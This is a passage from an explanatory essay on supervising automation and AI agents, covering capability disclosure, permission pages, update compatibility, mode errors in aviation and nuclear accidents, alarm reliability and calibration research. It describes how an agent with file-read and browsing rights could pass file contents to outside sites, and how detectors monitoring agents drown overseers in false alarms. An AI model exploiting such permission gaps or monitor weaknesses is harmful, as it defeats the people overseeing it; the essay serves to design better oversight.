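Few people read the manual before trying a new product, but most see its name. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. All five could steer and control speed in some conditions, but the driver had to supervise them constantly. The researchers gave respondents the systems' names but not the car makers'.

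When asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with about 3% for the others.

The survey measured opinions, not driving. It also can't separate the effect of the name "Autopilot" from the effect of its reputation, since many respondents had probably seen news stories or videos about Tesla's cars. But drivers who buy the car know that reputation too, and the manual has to overcome it.

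Under two of Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, designers should make clear at the start what a system can do and how well it can do it. A product's name may convey what it does but rarely how well. "Contract Assistant", for example, suggests that a program can read contracts. A user who also learns that it misreads about one date in twenty can decide whether checking every date takes longer than reading the contract.

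A single accuracy figure can still mislead users. Suppose the program is almost always right about dates in typed contracts but wrong about half the dates in scanned ones. If one contract in ten is a scan, the average error rate is about one date in twenty, which is too high for typed contracts and far too low for scans. A useful description of what the program can do should therefore name the conditions that affect its accuracy.

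### The freedom behind a chat box

The layout of conventional software gives users some idea of what it is free to do. A banking app has one screen for viewing a balance and another for making a payment, so a customer checking a balance can be fairly sure that no money will move. *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) recounts a 1997 debate in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman defended this style of interface on the grounds that it lets users predict what will happen. His opponent, Pattie Maes, argued for software agents that take on tasks for the user and act without waiting for instructions.

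When a chat window is connected to an agent, the user types into the same box, rather than using separate screens, to ask a question, have a document written or make something happen on the web. The wording of a request is a poor guide to its consequences. "Find me a cheaper flight to Oslo on Friday" could produce a list of fares, or it could lead an agent with access to a payment card to cancel the existing booking and buy another. "Let Anna know if the meeting moves" sounds like a small favour, but the agent may send a message that the user hasn't read to someone outside the company.

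Users can't always learn from experience what a request will do. If the provider connects the window to the user's email, the kind of request that used to produce only an answer may now lead the agent to act. Even a user who knows about the connection can't tell from the window how the agent will interpret a vague verb such as "sort out" or "deal with".

Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation. At level 3, a computer offers the person a few options. At level 5, it carries out an action if the person approves. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. Designers have often used the scale to describe a whole system, but an agent in a chat window may be at level 3 for one request and level 7 for the next, so users learn very little from a label such as "semi-autonomous".

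Permission settings can show users the most an agent could do, though not what it will do with each request. Someone who has given an agent no way to spend money doesn't have to wonder whether "find me a cheaper flight" will result in a purchase.

For this to work, the settings have to describe consequences and not just connections. A switch labelled "Email: on" doesn't distinguish between reading messages, saving a draft and writing to every customer. A page for a travel agent could instead look like this:

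| | May do without asking | May do after asking | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read events, add events | Move events with other guests | Delete events |
| Email | Search for bookings, save drafts | Send a message | Delete messages |
| Payment card | Nothing | Spend up to £200 per trip | Spend more than £200 per trip |
| Web | Open pages on listed travel sites | Submit a form | Open other sites |

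The last column is the most useful for a cautious user, but its entries, like the email agent's "drafts only" label, are reliable only if software outside the AI model enforces them.

Permissions can also combine to give an agent more freedom than any one of them suggests. Suppose an agent may read private files and open any web address, but may not send email. It can still pass information to outsiders by putting text from a file into a web address, because the site's owner receives that text when the agent requests the page. If a settings page lists "read files" and "browse the web" separately, with "send email" switched off, many users would believe that no information can get out. A better page would show the combined effect by warning that the agent can send file contents to any website.

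Permissions can also outlast the task they were granted for. A user who lets an agent edit a folder for an afternoon may not remember months later that the permission is still active. An agent that works through the user's own account may inherit all the user's permissions, including any that a colleague granted years ago for an unrelated project. The settings should therefore show when each permission ends and which account the agent uses.

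Most people will not study a page with forty rows, but presets can reduce the work. A preset named "Can look but not change anything" is easy to remember, and a user who chooses it can ignore most of the rows. "Balanced" is not a useful name because it doesn't tell the user what the agent can do.

### Limitations that people can learn

Pathologists who use an AI system to diagnose cancer have to decide what to do when it disagrees with them, so they have reason to ask about its limitations. In a study summarised by Hornbæk and colleagues, Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. To work well with the network, the pathologists needed a better idea of what it did well and where it fell short. They also asked about its training data and the goal its developers had in mind.

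Cai and colleagues' *"Hello AI"* (2019) explains why pathologists needed more than an explanation of each diagnosis. The pathologists compared the system to a colleague giving a second opinion. Doctors learn over time which colleagues tend to call borderline cases cancer, and they interpret each opinion accordingly. A network has a similar tendency if its developers tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, but a pathologist can't see this in a single result.

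The study shows what experts wanted to know but not whether the information improved their diagnoses. Still, much of what they asked for would fit on one page that a hospital could hand out before anyone uses the system.

Some limitations are much easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game set in an imaginary factory to test how well people learn such boundaries. Participants recruited online saw a series of objects that varied in features such as shape and colour, received an AI system's recommendation on whether each one was defective, and decided whether to rely on it. Feedback after each decision gave them a chance to work out when the system failed.

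The researchers varied the boundary's parsimony and stochasticity. Parsimony is the simplicity of the rule that describes the errors. "It fails on red objects" is more parsimonious than "it fails on small red squares and large blue circles". Stochasticity is how inconsistent the errors are. A system that fails on two-thirds of red objects has a more stochastic boundary than one that fails on all of them. People generally formed better mental models, and the human-AI team did better, when the errors followed a simple and consistent rule.

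This finding implies that two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If a contract program misreads every handwritten date but no others, its user will soon learn to check handwriting. If it makes the same number of errors spread evenly over all dates, the user has to check every date or accept the risk. The factory game made learning easier because it had few features and gave immediate feedback, whereas a lawyer may not discover a wrong date for months, if ever.

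Designers of language models often can't give users a rule as simple as "it fails on red objects". They may be able to simplify part of the boundary between success and failure by having the software refuse a class of documents, such as scans, on which the model is unreliable. The system can then do fewer tasks, but "it doesn't accept scans" is easier to remember than "it is sometimes wrong about scans". Where no such rule exists, the interface has to help users judge individual cases, for instance by displaying the system's confidence.

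The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association for people who study how humans work with technology, wants developers to disclose their systems' limitations. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, any known limit on the conditions in which a system is suitable "must be made transparent" to its users. For safety-critical systems, HFES also recommends training on capabilities, limitations and behaviour, and evidence that the training works for people new to the system.

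The word "known" leaves out many limitations. HFES points out that developers may be unaware of the biases a system has picked up from its training data, and that users are even less likely to know about them. It concludes that developers should be liable for how their systems perform, since it would be unfair to blame users for failures they could not foresee. Liability could give developers a reason to look for limitations before release, but it could also encourage them to publish a list of warnings so long that no one reads it. With agents, too little information is currently the more common problem. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that most developers publish little about safety testing.

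### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned where a system fails can suddenly lose that knowledge. Suppose a program checks 1,000 insurance claims and gets 200 wrong. Its user has worked with it for a year, knows which kinds of claims it tends to get wrong, and catches 90% of its errors. The user corrects 180 claims and 20 errors remain, so together they are right 98% of the time.

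The developer then releases a version that gets only 100 claims wrong, but on kinds of claims that the old version handled well. The user has no reason to check those and spots only one error in five, so 80 errors remain and the user and the system together are right 92% of the time. Four times as many errors get past the user as with the old version, even though the new version makes half as many.

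In general, if the system's error rate is e and the user catches a share d of the errors, the accuracy of the pair is:

1 − e × (1 − d)

This assumes that the user corrects every error they spot and never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| | System's error rate (e) | Share of errors caught (d) | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| New version, errors in unfamiliar places | 10% | 20% | 92% |
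| New version, errors in familiar places | 10% | 90% | 99% |

With the errors in unfamiliar places, the user would have to catch 80% of them to do as well as before. That may be possible after some months, but the user first has to notice that the errors have moved. Until then, the user also wastes time checking the kinds of claims that the old version got wrong.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in a second paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They propose measuring an update's compatibility with its users' experience as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the insurance example, the old version was right about 800 claims. If all 100 new errors fall among those, the new version is right about 700 of the 800, so compatibility is 87.5%. If the old version also made all of the new version's errors, compatibility is 100%.

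The researchers found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks, which included predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan. They then changed the training to penalise new errors more heavily than errors the old version had also made. This made updates more compatible, but beyond a certain point it reduced accuracy somewhat. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a system relies on its user to catch mistakes. Only the system's own accuracy matters if nobody reviews the output. But if a person is supposed to review every case, the number of new errors determines how many mistakes get through, and a developer who reports only that errors have fallen by half has left that number out.

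Compatibility is also a rough measure because it counts every new error equally, although some are obvious to any user and others are nearly invisible. Preserving old errors to keep a system familiar could be unacceptable if those errors mostly affect one group of people.

HFES instead recommends new training each time a developer updates the software of a safety-critical system. This is realistic for an aircraft or a hospital device that changes once or twice a year. It is much harder for an online AI system whose provider may change the model every few weeks, sometimes without visibly changing the chat window. A short notice could still help if it described what had got worse as well as what had improved: "This version reads scanned contracts more accurately, but it now makes more mistakes with foreign currencies." To write such a notice, the developer has to compare the two versions case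 by case, because comparing their average scores would not reveal that anything had got worse.

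## Showing what the system is doing now

Users can learn from a manual that a system has two modes, but before they act, they also have to know which one is active, and only a live display can show that.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that issues refunds. In test mode it goes through every step except the payment, and in live mode it pays real money to customers. An employee who supervises the agent needs to know five things:

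| What the employee needs to know | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | "Running" | "Live: customers receive money" |
| Who or what changed the mode | Nothing | "Switched from test to live at 14:02 by the daily schedule" |
| Present action | "Working" | "Refunding £60 for order 4417" |
| Next intended action | Nothing | "Next: email the customer" |
| Real effect | "Refund sent" | "Refund requested at 14:05, bank has not confirmed" |

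It matters who or what changed the mode, because a colleague who switched the agent to live mode probably had a reason, while an automatic switch may be a mistake that will happen again. Seeing the next action gives the employee time to object. Evidence of the real effect has to come from the bank, because the agent's own record shows only what it requested.

Pilots want much the same information. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists the questions pilots ask when they describe incidents with cockpit automation, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" One pilot complained, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

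### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error happens when a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown in which the person loses track of the mode and the machine interprets the same input differently depending on the mode. The email agent's "Finish" button invited this error because it saved a draft in one mode and sent it in the other.

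Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed modes only when the user did something. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, extended the idea to machines that people supervise. Extra modes give the supervisor more ways to do a task, but also more to learn and keep track of. Modern automation can also change modes by itself, so a supervisor can make a mode error by missing a change they should have reversed.

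An Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, in 1990 shows how hard modes can be to track. The crew had put the autopilot into "open descent", apparently without realising it. In this mode the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down. Pilots could enter the mode in three ways. One was to select a lower altitude, but this worked only if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

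An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its user didn't expect or fails to do something the user expected. Woods and Sarter point out that the misunderstanding starts earlier, when the user's beliefs about the machine stop matching its settings. Flight crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's strange behaviour rather than from the displays. For instance, they may notice the aircraft flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to react. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the display gives weak feedback about what the machine is doing and will do next.

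Their evidence includes simulator studies. In one, 20 airline pilots had to abandon a take-off, and 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly. Later in the session, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, and its markings vanished from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice. When an agent's display loses contact with the agent, it should therefore show a message such as "no data since 14:05", which is much harder to miss than a blank screen.

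### Air Inter flight 148

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain at night in zero visibility, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had started its descent in the right place but came down at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

Pilots could set the A320 autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. They used the same knob for both and read both values in the same window. The correct angle for this approach was 3.3 degrees, which appeared as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode the window left off the last two digits, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

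An angle produces a rate of descent that depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet a minute, the aircraft would descend at roughly 850 feet a minute on a 3.3-degree path, because the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058. Entering the same digits in the wrong mode would make it descend almost four times as fast.

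Little else on the panel distinguished the two settings. Each click of the knob changed the value by 0.1 degrees or by 100 feet a minute, depending on the mode, so 33 clicks from zero set either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute. The letters identifying the mode were about a third the size of the numbers. The button for changing modes was some distance from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude display to metres.

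The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) states that the investigating commission could not establish the cause of the steep descent "with any degree of certainty". The commission considered two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have believed the autopilot was in angle mode because he had forgotten to switch modes or had pressed the wrong button. Or he may have known it was in vertical speed mode and mechanically entered the "33" he remembered from his briefing. The commission thought a fault in the control unit very improbable. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the accident, states that the inquiry found the mode mix-up "highly probable", which overstates the commission's confidence.

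The commission also could not show that the panel's layout had caused the error. But it had reasons beyond this flight to worry about the layout. Pilots often confused the two modes in training, and incident reports suggested that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, a crew in service made such an error and didn't notice it for some time. At least two earlier incidents, in different countries, closely matched one of the possible explanations. Neither the manufacturers nor the certification authorities had known about them.

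The crew had almost a minute to notice the descent. Their training taught them to enter a value on the panel and then check it on the main flight display. That display showed the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected angle or vertical speed, so they could not check the one value that mattered there. A box appeared around a newly active mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the letters inside to read them. The needle for vertical speed stopped moving at 2,000 feet a minute. Beyond that, a pilot had to read a two-digit number, which turned amber about 40 seconds before impact.

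The captain noticed that the aircraft was gaining speed and extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, but he apparently did not ask why the speed was rising. After a late change of plan, both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway and skipped the required height checks. They had only 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320. Better displays would have given them more chances to catch the error, but the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission put much of the blame on poor cross-checking.

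A later version of the panel shows all four digits, so the suspected setting now appears as "-3300". A pilot who means 3.3 degrees has a good chance of noticing the extra digits, whichever of the two probable explanations for the mistake is correct. The commission had also recommended showing the selected value on the main flight display, and the FAA's description of the A320 includes it there. A court acquitted Airbus's chief engineer of charges relating to the design, according to Flight International.

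A fault discovered eight months after the crash caused the control unit on another A320 to display the value the pilot had selected but pass a different one to the autopilot. Clearer digits would not have helped with this fault, because the pilot could read the command correctly and still be wrong about the descent.

### A command is not its effect

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Seconds later the control system signalled it to close, and a light on the control panel went out. The valve had stuck open, but the light responded to the electrical signal, not the valve's position. The operators took the unlit light to mean the valve was closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

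The operators had other evidence that the valve was open, because the pipe beyond it was unusually hot. But the valve had already been leaking before the accident, so they had another explanation for the heat. Another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. American regulators later required nuclear plants to show the actual position of such valves.

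A software agent can easily have the same fault. "Email sent" may mean that the agent called a mail function, that the mail server accepted the message, or that the message reached the recipient. If the label appears as soon as the agent calls the function, it is as uninformative as the light. The software can get better evidence by checking the result separately, for example by reading a file back after saving it. Until confirmation is available, the display should show the action as unconfirmed. It should also show the size of the effect. An agent that meant to delete one customer record but deleted 10,000 has completed its command, so "10,000 records deleted" is far more useful to an overseer than "deletion complete".

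The operators at Three Mile Island also faced an alarm flood. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and the presidential commission that investigated it found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than two hours behind.

Alarms in a flood can all be correct and still be of little use, because one failure changes many pressures, temperatures and water levels, and each can set off its own alarm. If an expired password stops 40 of an agent's tasks, the overseer needs one message about the password with a count of the affected tasks, not 40 error messages. Grouping can hide a second, unrelated failure, so the overseer should be able to open the group, and the software should leave out of it any failure that the password doesn't explain.

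### How often an alarm is right

False alarms are a separate problem, and a detector that sounds accurate can produce a great many of them. Suppose the refund agent makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 actions. A detector catches 95% of these mistakes and also raises an alarm on 5% of the harmless actions. In 100,000 actions:

- The agent makes 100 mistakes, and the detector catches 95 of them.
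- The other 99,900 actions are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm on 4,995 of them.
- The employee receives 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are real. That is 1.9%.

If p is the share of actions that are faults, d is the share of faults the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that set it off, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more faults. Even with perfect detection, only 2% of the alarms would be real, because harmless actions cause nearly all of them. If the detector reacts to only 0.1% of harmless actions, it raises about 100 false alarms alongside the 95 real ones, so about half of all alarms (48.7%) are real. To make nine in ten alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,000 harmless actions.

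When the agent makes fewer mistakes, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are real. If the agent improves to one mistake in 10,000 actions and the detector works as well as before, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, that share falls from about half to 9%. The employee then has even less reason to take an alarm seriously.

A second detector could screen the first one's alarms. With the same 95% and 5% rates, it would let through about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 27% of the remaining alarms would be real. Together, the detectors would miss five more mistakes than the first alone. This assumes that their errors are independent. If both are language models that flag the same harmless actions, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

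Whether an alarm that is probably false is worth checking depends on the size of the refund. With a 1.9% chance of being true, an alarm about a £60 refund means an expected loss of about £1.12, so checking it makes sense only if the check costs less than that. For a £5,000 refund, the expected loss is about £93. The shop could reasonably interrupt the employee for large refunds and leave small ones for a later review.

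### What people do with unreliable alarms

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to fewer alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

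Matching is a poor strategy when true and false alarms look the same. If the shop's employee responded to 1.9% of the 5,090 alarms at random, they would check about 95 alarms and find about two of the 95 real mistakes. This example illustrates the strategy but is not a prediction, because the experiment did not test alarms this unreliable.

False alarms can also do more damage than missed faults. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared automated aids prone to each kind of error. The aid prone to false alarms harmed performance more, because people became less ready to act on its alarms and less willing to assume all was well when it was silent. Yet silence from the shop's detector is very informative, because only about one in 19,000 actions that pass without an alarm is a mistake.

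People do not always start ignoring alarms, however. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored true ones more often or responded to them later. Controllers could also judge the danger from the aircraft on their screens, and they often acted before the warning came. An alarm is probably easier to tolerate when it comes with the evidence needed to check it than when it is only a red icon.

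Flight 148 had no ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and false alarms were part of the reason. Air Inter crews helped test early versions in the 1970s and got many unnecessary warnings. According to the FAA, the airline then chose not to install the system, and French rules did not require it. The United States did require it, despite false alarms there too. In the five years before 1975, American aircraft averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. There were none in 1975, two each in 1976 and 1977, one in 1978, and none in most years of the 1980s.

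This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other improvements in safety, but it suggests that an alarm with many false positives can still be worth having. An unnecessary climb takes a few minutes, while ignoring a correct warning can kill everyone on board. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission did not claim that the system would have saved flight 148. It also noted that some crews had switched such systems off or failed to react because the warning contradicted their understanding of the situation. It recommended better training and air traffic procedures that set off fewer false warnings.

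### One person and several agents

A person supervising several agents has to decide which one to look at. Magentic-UI, an experimental interface from Microsoft Research described by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues in 2025, lets a user run several tasks in parallel. A status indicator beside each task shows whether it is in progress, finished or waiting for the user. This is sensible because the user can find a stuck task without opening every one. But "in progress" doesn't distinguish an agent reading a web page from one filling in a payment form.

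The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents could exchange work, has similar categories. Its task states include "working", "input-required", "completed" and "failed". An agent can add a message with more detail, but a display that shows only the state will not distinguish harmless work from risky work. "Completed" is also the agent's own report, so, like the light at Three Mile Island, it is not independent evidence that the intended result occurred.

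Mode errors occur with agents in almost the same form. In 2025, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could press a key combination to step through modes in which the agent asked before editing files, edited them without asking, or only made plans. A label near the text box showed the current mode. A user can still press the keys once too often and select the wrong mode, or, with six sessions open, read the label in one window and type in another. Placing the label beside the text box helps because the user is most likely to look there just before giving an instruction.

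An agent's next intended action is harder to show than an autopilot's because an autopilot's next mode follows from fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model may revise its plan after every step. A display should therefore separate actions that the software has already queued from those the agent has only planned. It can reliably state "Will send this email in 30 seconds" if the software holds the email and runs the timer, but it should mark "Will then contact the supplier" as a forecast.

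Agents also provide fewer accidental clues than aircraft. Pilots can feel a steep descent or hear the engines change, and they notice many automation surprises from the aircraft's behaviour. An agent's mistake may first appear in a customer's inbox or on a bank statement, so its overseer depends more on the display. However, many agents can pause safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. A detector can hold a suspicious refund while the agent continues with others, giving the employee time to check it.

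Alarms become harder to manage as the number of agents grows. Eight agents that each take 200 actions an hour take 1,600 in total. At the original 5% false alarm rate, their overseer would receive about 80 false alarms an hour and one or two real ones. Woods and Sarter add that monitoring becomes more demanding when something goes wrong, which is when people have the least attention to spare. Eight agents that rely on the same payment service can all fail at the same moment, so their overseer may receive many alarms at once after hours of quiet. The evaluation of Magentic-UI covered the interface as a whole, so it does not show whether the status indicators help people notice trouble sooner in these conditions.

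## Showing when an output should be checked

Alarms catch only the errors that a detector recognises. Other errors reach the user without a warning, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Users need to check some outputs to protect themselves from these errors, but checking every output may take as much time as the system saves. An interface can help them choose which outputs to check by showing how confident the system is, explaining the answer, or showing the steps that led to it.

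### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Researchers have to measure the two separately because a single score can hide failure at one of them. Suppose an AI assistant sorts expenses for tax returns correctly 90% of the time. An accountant who accepts every answer unread will also be right 90% of the time but will catch none of the errors.

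*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. Both compare a person's answers before and after seeing the advice:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

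If the accountant's first answer is wrong and the advice is right in 40 cases, and the accountant switches in 30 of them, relative AI reliance is 75%. If the first answer is right and the advice is wrong in another 20 cases, and the accountant keeps the first answer in 8 of them, relative self-reliance is 40%. An accountant who always followed the advice would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

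A change to the interface can improve one measure and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features of a case had mattered. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The examples made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, including when they should have trusted their own judgment.

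These measures don't fit every situation, because many people ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own. Some researchers instead count how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found little research on whether they are valid across fields, so comparing percentages from different experiments is risky.

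### When a check is worth its cost

As with the refund alarms, a check is worth making when the expected loss is greater than the cost of checking. If p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of the check, the rule is:

p × L > c

Suppose a wrongly sorted expense costs an accountant's client £500, and checking an expense takes £10 of the accountant's time. The accountant should check whenever the chance of an error is above 2%, since 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02.

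If the assistant states that it is 99% certain, the expected loss is £5, so the accountant sensibly skips the £10 check. But if answers marked "99%" are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is £50. Over 1,000 such answers, skipping the check costs £40,000 more on average than checking would, even though the accountant follows the rule correctly every time.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If the check finds only a share d of errors, the left side becomes p × d × L. A quick look that catches half of errors is worth its £10 cost only when the chance of an error is above 4%.

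An interface can therefore help by giving the user a better estimate of p, by reducing the time or effort a check takes, or by making checks more likely to succeed. It does harm if it makes the user believe that p is low when it isn't.

### Stated confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it marks "80%", about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a system marks 60 answers "90%" and gets 45 right, the gap for that group is 15 points. If it marks another 40 answers "60%" and gets 24 right, the gap is zero. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

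Good calibration alone isn't enough to show a user which answers to check. An assistant that is right 90% of the time could mark every answer "90%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the accountant would have to check all 1,000 answers, at a cost of £10,000. Suppose the assistant instead marks 800 answers "99.5%" and 200 answers "52%", and both figures are accurate. It still gets 900 right, but the accountant can check only the doubtful 200 for £2,000 and accept about four errors among the rest, which cost another £2,000.

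This second ability is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Language models discriminate moderately well between their right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average score of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for a method that asks a model the same question repeatedly and measures how much its answers differ in meaning. The paper also gives an example of a model that has a well-calibrated confidence signal and gets 25% of its answers wrong. Because its right and wrong answers overlap in confidence, the model would have to discard more than half of its right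 answers to reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A user who checked the doubtful answers instead would spend much of the time confirming right answers.

Chat users usually don't see a confidence score and have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this by asking 301 participants to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers could calculate each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but the participants could not see it.

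When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kinds of question. Much of the models' information about which answers to doubt therefore did not reach the reader. Participants also had a much higher calibration error than the models, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because participants were overconfident.

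Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was right. Participants who read long explanations had an average AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 for those who read a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence considerably. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

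The participants' final answers were no more accurate, however. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, so knowing that an answer needed checking was of little use to them. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers also chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to more reliable answers would look overconfident on such questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for deciding what to check.

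Later work on showing uncertainty has had mixed results. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), highlighting a model's confidence helped people catch errors in one recent laboratory study. In another, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

### Explanations

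An explanation might help a user decide whether to check an output, by letting them follow the reasoning and see where it fails. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to this second result.

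What did matter was who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface, and an AI with the same accuracy, for three tasks. The results for two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
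|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight of very capable systems, because an overseer who can't do the task well may reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones.

The experiments behind these averages had very different results, and most of the explanations came from specialised systems older than today's chatbots. Comparing a person and an AI working together with whichever performs better alone is also a strict test. An organisation that keeps a person involved for legal or safety reasons may care more about how much the AI helps that person.

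A language model's fluent explanations could make its errors easier or harder to see. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this result is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

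*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall reliance score.

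In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to university entrance problems that few of them could solve, and paid them a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
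|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
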